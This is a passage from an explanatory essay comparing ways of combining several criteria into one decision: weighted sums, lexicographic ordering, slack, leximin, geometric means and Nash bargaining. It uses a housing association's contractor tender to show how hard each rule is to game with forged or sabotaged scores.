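Adjusting weights generally gives only coarse control over the solution. Stewart (2007), in *The essential multiobjectivity of linear programming*, describes a planning problem for a game reserve, in which the manager decides how many animals of three species to keep and how to dispose of the surplus. The four objectives have importance weights of 10, 8, 6 and 6 after rescaling. The best plan under the weighted sum scores 16.8, 30, 0 and 33, which is the maximum on the first objective, close to it on the second, and as bad as possible on the third, where 120 was achievable. Raising the third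 weight to nearly three times its original value doesn't change the plan. A further increase makes the scores jump to 4.8, 0, 120 and 33, with no compromise plan in between.

The feasible plans in this problem form a convex set, so every undominated plan gets the top score, or ties for it, under some set of weights. But a plan partway between two extremes can only tie with them, and only at the exact weight where they tie with each other. For this reason, Stewart calls a plain weighted sum poor practice and prefers methods in which further gains on a criterion count for less once that criterion is well satisfied. An association that lowers a weight in small steps could see no change at first and then a different winner.

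Lowering a weight has a drawback even when nobody cheats. The customer rating presumably reflects, in part, how contractors treat tenants, and at a weight of zero A and B tie, so the association loses its only reason for preferring B. The other signals also become easier to game. When the weight on rating drops from 1 to 0.5, the quality score C must exceed to beat B falls from 85 to 75, because B's honest lead on customer rating counts for less.

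Cutting the weight on quality does more damage. If the weight falls below one half, A beats B on the true scores, which is a loss of 10 points by the association's original priorities. The association would take that loss even on honest tenders, so the cut is worth making only if the signal is gamed often enough, or badly enough, that the losses it prevents outweigh this one.

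## Lexicographic ordering: deciding by the most important criterion first

Under a weighted sum, a forger can win the job with enough fake points on a minor signal, but under lexicographic ordering no number of fake points will work unless the leading options tie on every more important criterion.

The procedure is a series of maximisations, each over the options that survived the one before:

1. Find the highest score on the first criterion, *M*₁, and drop every option that scores below it.
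2. Among the options left, find the highest score on the second criterion, *M*₂, and drop every option below that.
3. Continue down the list until one option is left or the criteria run out.

Of the three original contractors, only A reaches *M*₁, which is 90 for safety, so the procedure stops after one step.

Optimisation software follows the same steps when there are too many options to list, such as all possible delivery routes. *Working With Multiple Objective*, from the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, describes how the user gives each objective a priority. The solver then optimises them in that order, considering at each step only solutions that don't worsen the higher-priority objectives. It combines objectives of equal priority into a weighted sum, so a planner can put safety first and a weighted sum of quality and rating second.

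### Properties

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* formally defines the order: one option ranks above another if the two differ and, for every criterion on which the first option is behind, it is ahead on an earlier one.

The ranking is complete because any two options either have identical scores and tie, or differ on some criterion, and the first criterion on which they differ decides the winner. It is also transitive. Suppose X and Y first differ on the second criterion, where X is ahead, and Y and Z first differ on the third, where Y is ahead. Then all three tie on the first criterion, and X is ahead of both Y and Z on the second, so X beats Z. The same argument works wherever the first differences fall.

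The ranking also respects dominance, because an option that dominates another scores better on the first criterion where the two differ. It needs only the order of the scores within each criterion.

Lexicographic ordering is not continuous. Suppose firm C scores 85 for safety, 40 for quality and 50 for customer rating, and a rival bidder scores 0 for both quality and customer rating. The rival ranks above C if its safety score is 85.1, or even 85.0001, a difference no inspector could detect. If its safety score is exactly 85, the two tie on safety and the rival ranks below C because its quality score is 40 points lower.

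There isn't much room for a gentler rule that also ignores the size of trade-offs. Fishburn (1976) studied preferences that depend only on the direction of the difference on each criterion, not its size. Under the most restrictive ordering assumption he considers, such preferences must be lexicographic.

### Turning the order into a single number

Whether a single total can reproduce the lexicographic order depends on how finely the scores can vary. If they vary continuously, no total can, a result that goes back to Debreu's *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (1954).

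The standard argument that no function *u* can give every option a number in the right order needs only two criteria, here safety and quality. Suppose such a function exists. If two options share a safety score *x* and have qualities of 0 and 1, the second wins the tie-break, so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers. For any higher safety score *z*, safety decides, so *u*(*z*, 0) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1), and the gap for *z* lies wholly above the gap for *x*. Every safety score therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each safety score can be matched with a different fraction. But safety scores form a continuum, which has more points than there are fractions, so *u* cannot exist.

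In 1960 the economist John Chipman got round this by replacing the single number with an ordered list of utility functions. The first function that gives two options different values determines which is preferred. Chipman showed that every preference can be represented this way.

Recorded scores come in steps, though, so a single number can represent the lexicographic order. If safety, quality and rating are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a weighted sum with weights 10,201, 101 and 1 reproduces the order exactly. A one-point lead on safety adds 10,201 to the total, while a rival can gain at most 100 × 101 + 100 = 10,200 on the other two criteria together. Likewise, when safety is tied, a one-point lead on quality adds 101, and a rival can gain at most 100 on rating. The total is the number whose base-101 digits are the three scores.

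With these weights, A totals 924,210, C totals 871,175 and B totals 722,220, which matches the lexicographic order. So on a fixed whole-number scale, lexicographic ordering gives the same ranking as a weighted sum, with weights that few buyers would give if asked for exchange rates between the criteria.

The weights depend on the size of the scoring steps. If the inspector scores in tenths of a point, each scale has 1,001 levels and the weights become 1,002,001, 1,001 and 1. They grow quickly as criteria are added. Eight criteria on whole-number scales produce totals of around 10¹⁶, more than double-precision arithmetic can hold exactly. Gurobi advises against very large weights, because they cause numerical problems, and very small ones, because the solver may in effect ignore the objective. This is a good reason for software to handle the objectives one at a time.

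### What a forger has to change

The whole-number version is a weighted sum, so the flip point is again the gap in totals divided by the signal's weight. C trails A by 53,035. To catch up, it would need 53,035 extra points on customer rating, which has a weight of 1, or 526 on quality, which has a weight of 101. Both are impossible on a scale that ends at 100, and C would still come second even if it forged perfect scores on both criteria.

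C needs six more safety points to win, since 53,035 ÷ 10,201 is about 5.2, which means raising its safety score from 85 to 91. At 90, it would only tie with A on safety and would lose on quality, 40 to 60.

Under the equal-weight sum, C could win by forging any single signal except safety, and the smallest forgery that worked took 46 points. Under the lexicographic rule, safety is the only single signal C can forge to win, and the forgery takes 6 points. The association then gets a contractor that is worse than A in every respect.

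The lower criteria do not limit the damage when the top score is gamed. A firm with a true safety score of 10, and 0 for both quality and rating, gets the job if it can put 91 on the safety form. If the scores were added instead, the same firm would total 91 against B's 220 and lose.

A cheat with good scores on the less important criteria doesn't have to inflate its safety score quite as much. B can win by raising its safety score from 70 to 90, because its genuine quality score of 80 then breaks the tie with A. A cheat can also lower a rival's score instead of raising its own. C wins if it gets A's safety score down to 84.

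Whether this is a weakness depends on where the safety score comes from. If an independent inspector produces it, the association can spend its whole checking budget on that one signal and mostly ignore fake reviews, which is an advantage over the sum. If it comes from the contractor's own accident log, the entire decision depends on a document the contractor writes.

### Ties and decimal places

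Work quality affects the choice only when two or more contractors share the top safety score. How often that happens depends on how many levels the inspector's safety scale has. Suppose each of three contractors is equally likely to get any score on it, independently of the others.

| Safety scale | Levels | Chance that the top score is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 62.5% |
| Five grades | 5 | 28% |
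| Ten grades | 10 | 14.5% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 100 | 101 | 1.5% |
| Tenths of a point from 0 to 100 | 1,001 | 0.15% |

Real scores bunch together, so ties will be more common than this, but it is still true that the finer the top signal, the less the other criteria count. An association that announces "safety first, then workmanship" and scores safety to one decimal place in practice decides on safety alone. It probably didn't mean to, and whoever designed the form may never have thought of the number of decimal places as a policy choice.

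A finer scale also makes the forger's task a little easier, since C needs only 90.1 instead of 91. And it makes the ranking more sensitive to noise. If the inspector would score the same firm 88 one week and 91 the next, a lead of a tenth of a point carries almost no information about safety, yet it overrides any difference in quality.

Coarse scales have the reverse effect. They hand decisions to the second criterion, and forging the second criterion starts to pay. In the limiting case every option ties on the first criterion, for example because all of them score zero, and the second criterion takes over completely. (This happens in the training of language models, with consequences that a later section describes.)

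### When the first criterion is uncertain

The scores so far have been known, but more often a buyer knows only how likely various outcomes are. The natural extension is to calculate each option's expected score on every criterion and compare the lists of expected scores lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives this rule from axioms about preferences between gambles.

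The result is hard to accept. If two firms have a safety score of 90 and one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out a point better, that firm's expected safety score is 90.000001. It gets the job even if it scores 0 for quality and its rival scores 100. A bidder could exploit this without forging anything, because between firms that are level on safety, an unprovable claim to a very slightly better chance would decide who gets the job.

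Philosophers know this as the problem of risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises it against moral theories that give one consideration absolute priority over another, such as the view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good might come of it. Suppose an act has a probability *p* of violating the top priority but would certainly do a great deal of lower-priority good. Such a theory can respond in one of three ways.

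- **Any chance at all forbids the act.** Then courts may never punish anyone, because no conviction is ever certain. The same line applied to goods gives equally odd results. If the creation of artistic masterpieces took priority over modest improvements in poor people's lives, all charitable money would go to art, since paying almost anybody to paint has some minute chance of producing a masterpiece.
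- **Only certainty forbids the act.** Then the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- **The act becomes forbidden above some threshold probability *t*.** This sounds like common sense, but risks that are acceptable one at a time add up. With a threshold of 1%, a court may convict a defendant who has a 0.9% chance of being innocent, and may convict a second on the same evidence. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1.8%, so convicting both is forbidden, although each conviction is permissible whether or not the other happens.

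One reply is to apply the threshold to everything a person or institution does over time. Huemer points out that a court system could then break the rule over millions of trials even if it convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold. If each juror answered only for their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

Another reply is to apply the threshold separately to each potential victim. A counterexample sets the threshold at 10% and gives a soldier two ways to end a war. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so under this rule the soldier should use the missile.

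Huemer concludes that it is simplest to give up absolute priority. If a breach that is certain to occur weighs *W* against an act, a breach with probability *p* weighs *p* × *W*, and *W* can be very large without being infinite.

Others defend priority by changing the arithmetic. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) starts with a doctor choosing between three drugs for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure it, but they carry a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of a fatal reaction. If the theory expresses the priority of life by giving death infinite disvalue, all three drugs have an infinite expected loss and rank equally, which is absurd.

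Comparing lists of expected values, with deaths first, fixes this because the third drug has the lowest expected number of deaths. Smith credits this method to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* takes a related approach to catastrophic environmental harm.

The lists still rule out a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, since the drive carries some tiny risk of killing somebody. Lee-Stronach's second device, which Smith also adopts, lets the decision-maker disregard risks below a *de minimis* level, meaning risks too small to matter. But many such risks can add up to a large one, so the trouble with thresholds could return. Smith's solution is to define negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, and to keep probabilities for the rest of the calculation. Abnormality doesn't accumulate as probability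 does, because a long list of very abnormal outcomes need be no less abnormal than the least abnormal one on it. Presumably, though, a one-in-a-million risk from a fair lottery would count in full, since no ticket is a more abnormal winner than any other.

Finite weights look like the more usable reply for a housing association. The association would treat the whole-number scores as utilities and apply weights of 10,201, 101 and 1 to the expected scores. A firm that offers a chance *p* of one extra safety point gains 10,201*p*, while a rival that is certain to lead by 20 points on quality gains 2,020. The safety claim now wins only if *p* is above about 20%. These weights give the same ranking as the strict rule whenever the whole-number scores are known, and the rankings differ only when scores are uncertain.

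However, the 20% comes from the arbitrary choice of scale, and scoring in tenths lowers it to 2%. A buyer who uses this method should set the exchange rate deliberately rather than let the number of decimal places determine it.

### Slack

Another way to soften the rule is *slack*, called a tolerance in the solver manuals, which is a margin within which two scores on a higher criterion count as tied. AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization*, which documents a modelling system that passes problems to Gurobi, gives an example with two objectives to minimise. If the best value of the first objective is 100 and its tolerance is 20, the second step minimises the second objective among all solutions that score 120 or less on the first. If a user sets both an absolute and a percentage tolerance, the looser one applies. In purely linear problems the setting controls something else, so a user who wants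 this margin has to add a dummy yes-or-no variable to the model.

The top safety score among the contractors is 90. A still wins with any slack below 20. C also qualifies at a slack of 5 but scores lower than A on quality. At a slack of 20, B qualifies too and wins on quality.

With slack, the rule can also pick an option that no weighted sum would, such as the fourth contractor, D, which scores 78, 68 and 64. If the slack is at least 12 but less than 20, D qualifies on safety and B does not, and D has the best quality score of those left. This favours slack for an association that wants a decent all-rounder with a good safety record.

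Slack makes some kinds of gaming harder and others easier. With a slack of 5 and the original three contractors, C must now push its safety score above 95 to win on safety alone, because at 91 A is still within the margin. But C could instead win by forging a quality score above 60, which would not have helped it before. B now needs to inflate its safety score less, because 85 is enough to qualify.

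Measuring slack from the best score also makes the result depend on who bids. With a slack of 20, B wins. If another firm enters with 91 for safety and 0 for everything else, the cut-off rises from 70 to 71, B drops out, and A wins on quality. The new firm loses, but someone who wants A to win could have arranged its bid, and its safety score might still be honest.

### Slack between pairs, and the cycle it creates

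If the panel compares options two at a time and applies the slack to each pair, the dependence on other bidders goes away, but the preferences can become intransitive, as Tversky (1969) showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his example, an employer regards intelligence as far more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the candidate with the higher score when the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced one otherwise. Tversky called this structure a *lexicographic semiorder*.

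His example has three candidates and a margin that he leaves as a symbol. With a margin of 5 points, the scores become:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 |
| Y | 15 | 20 |
| Z | 20 | 10 |

X and Y differ by 5 points on intelligence, which is within the margin, so X wins on experience. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is 10 points ahead of X on intelligence, so Z beats X, which makes the preferences circular.

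If a panel compares two candidates and then compares the winner with the third, the candidate considered last always gets the job. If the panel starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z; if it starts with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore choose the winner without changing any scores.

Tversky then tested whether people choose like this. He offered students pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number and the chance as a sector of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked much alike. Eight of 18 students showed the predicted pattern in a first session and came back for five more. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, one student preferred the larger prize in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the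 time. Six of the eight had circular preferences of this kind, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five.

In a second experiment, on choosing between college applicants, 15 students selected from 36 produced circular triples 30.7% of the time. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the margin model predicted 30.2%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular, and one, when shown his choices, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

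Tversky picked participants who already tended to choose this way and designed the options to elicit the pattern, so his results can't show how common it is. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data along with later studies and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder.

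That dispute is about psychology, but a panel that writes the margin into its rules will get the circle by arithmetic alone whenever the scores follow the same pattern as those of X, Y and Z. Fishburn likewise lists judgement thresholds as a source of cyclic preferences, citing his own 1974 survey, *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*, among others.

Smoothing the margin doesn't prevent circular preferences. Tversky considered every rule that takes the difference between two options on each criterion, converts it into an advantage by some continuous increasing function, and adds up the advantages. He proved that with three or more criteria, such a rule is transitive only if all the functions are linear, which makes it a weighted sum of the criterion values. So a panel that plays down small differences pair by pair, however gradually, will have circular preferences among some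 possible options.

Fixed grades avoid this problem. If the inspector groups safety scores into bands of ten before anyone compares the bids, ties are consistent and no bidder can move the boundaries. But a firm scoring 79 has a strong incentive to gain one more point.

### A fixed safety threshold

The coarsest grading has a single boundary. Suppose the association decides that a safety score of 70 is good enough and caps the signal there, so higher scores earn no further credit. All three contractors then tie on safety and B wins on quality, as when the inspector graded everything from 70 upwards "good".

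In 1998, Gábor and colleagues brought thresholds like these into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues published learning algorithms for objectives in strict order of priority and proved that the algorithms converge.

A cap differs slightly from a *gate*, a minimum that an option must meet before its other signals count. If every bidder falls short of 70, the association can still rank them by safety under a cap, but under a gate it has nobody to hire. A gate can also come before a sum or a product.

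With the threshold in place, quality becomes the signal worth faking. The table gives the score C must exceed on a single signal to win the job if its other scores stay the same.

| Rule | Honest winner | Safety (now 85) | Quality (now 40) | Rating (now 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | B | Impossible | 85 | 95 |
| Strict lexicographic | A | 90 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Lexicographic, slack of 5 on safety | A | 95 | 60 | Impossible |
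| Lexicographic, safety capped at 70 | B | Impossible | 80 | Impossible |

Whether the cap is an improvement depends on which of the two files is easier to tamper with. Forging a safety score now helps only firms below 70, and such a firm still has to beat B on quality. The firm with a true safety score of 10 and no other strengths can no longer win by forging one number, which is a clear gain over the strict rule.

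The threshold creates a new weakness for bids close to it. B's safety score is exactly at the threshold of 70, so a rival who gets one point taken off that score moves the job to A. An association that sets the threshold after seeing the bids can do the same by choosing 71.

### Leximin

Some authors use "lexicographic" for a different rule, usually called *leximin*, which compares options by their worst scores, then by their second-worst scores if those tie, and so on. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) uses the term this way. Of the three lists (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1), leximin picks the first. The first two lists have a worst score of 2, compared with 1 for the third, and the first ranks higher than the second because its second-worst score is 4 rather than 3. A lexicographic ordering that treats the first position as most important would pick the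 third list, because it has an 8 there.

Leximin gives no criterion priority. B wins the repair job because its worst score is 70, compared with 60 for A and 40 for C. Leximin compares quality scores directly with safety scores, so it needs all the signals on a common scale, which ordinary lexicographic ordering does not need.

Leximin, like lexicographic ordering, can be sensitive to tolerances. Abernethy and colleagues show that when software solves each step only approximately, the answer can be far from the true one, however small the error. This can happen when the options form a curved region, but not when they form a convex region with flat faces.

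A forged score helps under leximin only if it replaces the option's worst one. C cannot win the job by forging any one score, because raising its quality score leaves its rating of 50 as the worst, and raising either of the others leaves its quality score of 40. A cannot win by forging only one score either, because it has two scores of 60. The rule is most vulnerable to a firm with a single bad score. A firm with 90 for safety, 90 for quality and 40 for customer rating would beat B by forging its rating up to 70. A firm can also win by lowering a rival's score, and A would take the job from B by pushing any one of B's three scores below 60.

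## Geometric aggregation: multiplying the signals

Lexicographic ordering stops fake reviews from winning a contract by leaving the reviews out of almost every decision. Geometric aggregation keeps all the criteria in play but makes a weak score harder to cover up. Each option's score is again the weighted product

*G* = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ

If the weights add up to one, *G* falls somewhere between the option's lowest and highest signals.

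Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln *G* = *w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ ln *x*ₙ

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal percentage changes. A 10% rise in a signal therefore has the same effect on the score wherever the signal starts. For quality, that rise is 4 points for C, which starts at 40, and 8 points for B, which starts at 80. With equal weights, a 10% rise in safety also has the same effect as a 10% rise in quality.

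The exchange rate between two criteria therefore depends on the option's scores, whereas in a sum it is fixed. For C, which scores 85 for safety and 40 for quality, a point of quality is worth about 2.1 points of safety. For B, which scores 70 and 80, it is worth only about 0.9. The signals must not be negative, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive one.

### Between the average and the minimum

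The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the *power means*. With weights that add up to one, the power mean with exponent *p* is

*M*ₚ = (*w*₁*x*₁^*p* + *w*₂*x*₂^*p* + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 the weighted power mean is the weighted average. As *p* falls to 0 it approaches the weighted geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest signal. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) gives axioms that single out this family. One requires that doubling every signal doubles the result.

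The table shows the contractors' scores under four members of the family, with equal weights. The last row shows C after it forges a perfect customer rating.

| | Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | Geometric mean (*p* → 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Minimum (*p* → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 60 |
| B | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 70 |
| C | 58.3 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 40 |
| C with a forged rating of 100 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 40 |

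B is a good all-rounder, so its score barely changes until the last column. The forgery adds nearly 17 points to C's arithmetic mean, 14 to its geometric mean and nothing to its minimum. It gets C the job only under the arithmetic mean.

Judging by the minimum seems the safest choice against a single inflated signal, because inflating one signal can raise an option's score only as far as its second-lowest signal. But the rule ignores all the other signals. It ranks a contractor with 71 on every criterion above one with 70, 100 and 100, and it ties two contractors whose worst scores are equal, even when one dominates the other. Leximin, from the previous section, breaks those ties. The weights also drop out in the limit, so the association can't make safety count most. And anybody who can push one of a rival's signals down can pull the rival's overall score down to the same level.

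Members of the family with *p* below 1 can also pick all-rounders that no weighted sum picks. Suppose one option scores 90 and 10 on two criteria, another scores 10 and 90, and a third scores 45 on both. The third loses under every weighted sum, but its product is 2,025, against 900 for each of the others. The effect is weaker when the options resemble each other. Contractor D, with 78, 68 and 64, can't win under any positively weighted product either, because each of its scores is below the geometric average of A's and B's scores on that criterion (79.4, 69.3 and 64.8).

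### Nash's bargaining solution

The main theoretical argument for multiplying comes from bargaining between people. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people, such as an employer and a labour union, who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. Each has an expected-utility function, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash sets both zeros at the outcome in which the two don't cooperate. The units stay arbitrary, so the model gives no way to compare the size of the two people's gains, and adding them would be meaningless.

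He then makes three assumptions about the agreement that rational people would reach:

- No other available agreement is better for both of them.
- If some of the agreements they didn't choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- If the situation is the same from both sides, they gain equally.

Only the agreement with the highest product of the two gains satisfies all three. To prove this, Nash takes that agreement and chooses the units so that it gives each person a gain of 1. No agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with most of the probability on (1, 1), would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries between agreements as available agreements.

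The set of agreements therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every agreement in the square were available, the first and third assumptions would select (1, 1). Going back to the real set removes only agreements the two didn't choose, so by the second assumption they still choose (1, 1).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without using money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and gets things worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains is 60. If their utilities were comparable, the gains could be added, and the total would rise from 17 to 18 if Bill gave only the book for the same three items, but Jack would gain nothing. Later versions of the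 theory drop the symmetry assumption and raise the gains to unequal powers, which act as weights.

Economists who study fair division apply the same idea to any number of people and call the geometric mean of their utilities *Nash welfare*. According to *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022), it rises when a limited amount of value moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. It gives the same ranking whatever the units, like the product of the contractors' scores. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) notes that this property characterises it.

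An allocation of indivisible goods is envy-free up to one good if nobody would prefer another person's bundle once some one item was removed from it. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) considers rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of everybody's utilities. It proves that, among these, only maximising the product of utilities guarantees this kind of fairness whenever the goods can be divided so that everybody gets something they value. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) gives a similar result for a looser standard that allows removing *k* items.

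The argument about units carries over from people to criteria, but the fairness results are of little use for comparing contractors, because envy arises between people, not criteria. An association that doesn't know how a point of safety compares with a point of quality is in Nash's position, as long as each criterion has a meaningful zero. Nash's zero was the outcome without a deal. The association's nearest equivalent would be the score at which hiring the contractor is no better than leaving the repair undone, and a surveyor's scale is unlikely to start there.

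### Garrabrant's argument and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, gives the product a much wider role. His essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, including Kelly betting, a rule for choosing how much to stake on a gamble. One of the essays, *The Geometric Expectation*, defines this average as the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. Garrabrant suggests that humans evolved to lean towards geometric maximisation, and that the community he writes for has moved too far away from it.

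For a group, or for one person with several goals, his rule first takes the ordinary expected utility for each member or goal and then takes the geometric mean of those utilities. The second step breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same chance of a third option is mixed into both.

In Garrabrant's example, a couple, Alice and Bob, must choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob might get a job in California that matters a great deal to him. Garrabrant gives no exact utilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

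| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Product | 24 | 32 | 80 |

If California is out of the question, the couple chooses Boston over Atlanta because the product of their utilities is 32 for Boston and 24 for Atlanta. Now suppose that Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, and that they must choose a fallback city in advance. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 4.4 and Bob's is 16.8, for a product of 73.9. With Boston, the figures are 4 and 17.6, for a product of 70.4. They therefore choose Atlanta, although the only change is that both plans now include the same chance of California. Bob's expected utility is already so high that choosing Boston over Atlanta would raise it by only 5%, while choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's by 10%.

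Garrabrant thinks the couple are right. Bob does very well in most of the possible futures, so it's fair for Alice to get her way in the others.

A critic could try to make money from them by waiting until the job falls through and then offering to let them switch to Boston for a penny, since they prefer Boston whenever those two cities are the only choices. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they follow the plan they made when California was still possible. This blocks the trick, but it makes their choice depend on a future they now know won't happen.

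Another objection is that the couple aren't violating the axiom. "Atlanta after Bob lost the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" could count as different outcomes, and a utility function that gives them different values can explain both choices without violating independence. This is formally correct, but if outcomes can be divided this finely, almost any pattern of choices can be made to fit the axiom, which then loses most of its content.

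The objection about compensation is more practical. If Bob could pay Alice for moving to Boston, both might prefer that to Garrabrant's plan. Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and then compensate each other, but his example assumes that Alice and Bob can't.

The conflict with independence also depends on whether the couple multiplies or averages first. If they multiplied first and then averaged over the uncertainty, Boston would be the better fallback (70.4 to 68.8) and they would satisfy independence. But by Harsanyi's theorem they would have to give up Pareto indifference, so they could rank one plan above another even when the two were equally good for Alice and equally good for Bob.

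For the housing association, the order of averaging and multiplying doesn't matter while the scores are known, because there is nothing to average. If the scores are uncertain, it makes more sense to multiply first and then average. Garrabrant's order, which averages first, is a way of being fair to Alice, and it's hard to see why the same fairness should apply to work quality.

### The flip point is a ratio

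Under the sum, a forger has to make up a difference, but under the product the forger has to make up a ratio. Raising signal *i* from *x* to *x*′ multiplies an option's score by (*x*′ ÷ *x*)^*w*ᵢ, so C overtakes B when

*x*′ > *x* × (*G*_B ÷ *G*_C)^(1 ÷ *w*ᵢ)

With weights of 1, the scores are 392,000 for B and 170,000 for C, and the ratio is 2.306. C has to multiply one of its signals by more than that. (Weights of one third give the same answer, because the ratio of the geometric means is 1.321, and cubing it gives 2.306.)

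| Signal to forge | Must exceed, equal-weight sum | Must exceed, product |
|---|---|---|
| C, safety (85) | 130 (impossible) | 196 (impossible) |
| C, quality (40) | 85 | 92.2 |
| C, rating (50) | 95 | 115.3 (impossible) |
| A, safety (90) | 100 (impossible) | 108.9 (impossible) |
| A, quality (60) | 70 | 72.6 |
| A, rating (60) | 70 | 72.6 |

C can no longer win by faking its customer rating, since it would need more than 115 on a scale that ends at 100. It can still win by faking work quality, its weakest signal, above 92. To win, C would need to raise quality by about 52 points, rating by 65 or safety by 111, compared with 45 for any one of them under the sum. In general, inflating the lowest signal by a point raises the product most, and inflating a signal that is already high raises it less. One more point on a score of 40 adds 2.5% to the product, while one more on a score of 85 adds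 1.2%.

This is a good pattern if the lowest signal is hard to fake. For C, it means the surveyor's reports need the most checking and the reviews need less. But every bidder has a different weakest signal, so a buyer who can check only one source won't know in advance which to check.

A cheater sometimes needs a lower forged score under the product than under the sum. B's scores are close together, which gives it a high product for its total. Suppose the leader instead had 100, 100 and 30, and a challenger with 60 on everything forged one signal. To win under the sum, the challenger would need more than 110 on that signal, which is impossible. Under the product, 84 would be enough. So multiplying protects a leader with balanced scores from a cheater with uneven ones, but it can make a leader with uneven scores easier for a balanced cheater to beat.

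The product has a clearer advantage when a signal has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the association counts positive reviews, 70 for B and 50 for C, and lowers only the weight on reviews. The table gives the number of positive reviews that C must exceed.

| Weight on reviews | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 10,284 |

If the weight *w* is 0.1 and each fake review costs £1, cheating costs C £271 under the sum and £10,235 under the product. Because the weight is an exponent in the product's formula, the cost of cheating grows exponentially in 1 ÷ *w*, whereas under the sum it grows only in proportion to 1 ÷ *w*.

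Lowering the weight on reviews works less well against A, because the product of A's safety and quality scores is only 4% lower than B's. To beat B, A needs more than 73 reviews at a weight of 1 and more than 100 at a weight of 0.1. Under the sum, A needs more than 70 at any weight, so multiplying is still some improvement.

### Sabotage and the veto by zero

The same arithmetic hurts an honest bidder when somebody lowers one of its scores. Suppose the bidder scores 80 on each of ten equally weighted signals. If a saboteur gets one of them down to 0, the arithmetic mean drops to 72, but the product and the geometric mean both drop to 0. If the saboteur gets the signal down to 1 instead, the geometric mean is about 52.

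Against a rival that scores 70 on all ten signals, the sabotaged option still wins under the sum even if its sabotaged signal scores 0. Under the product, it loses once that signal falls below 21. The product therefore gives everyone who controls a signal a veto, and the number of potential saboteurs grows with the number of criteria.

Small acts of sabotage are less of a concern. To take the repair job from B by posting bad reviews, A has to push B's rating below 60 under the sum but below 58 under the product, so the product is slightly safer here. The product is more of a problem when scores are near the bottom of the scale, where a few points can be a large percentage.

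A zero can appear without sabotage. If a new firm has no reviews yet and a clerk enters the missing score as 0, the product is 0 and the firm loses, whatever its other scores are.

Sometimes the buyer wants a veto. An association might decide that no standard of workmanship makes up for a contractor whose last three scaffolds collapsed. It should then set a gate on safety and use the product for the contractors that pass. A gate applies only to the criterion the buyer chose, while a product gives a veto to every criterion with a positive weight, including the customer rating.

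### Floors

The usual protection is a *floor*, the lowest value at which a signal counts. Anything lower is treated as if it were at the floor, which limits the damage that one signal can do. The size of the limit depends heavily on where the floor is. For the option with nine signals at 80 and one that a saboteur has pushed to 0, the geometric mean is:

| Floor | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 |
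| 1 | 52 |
| 10 | 65 |
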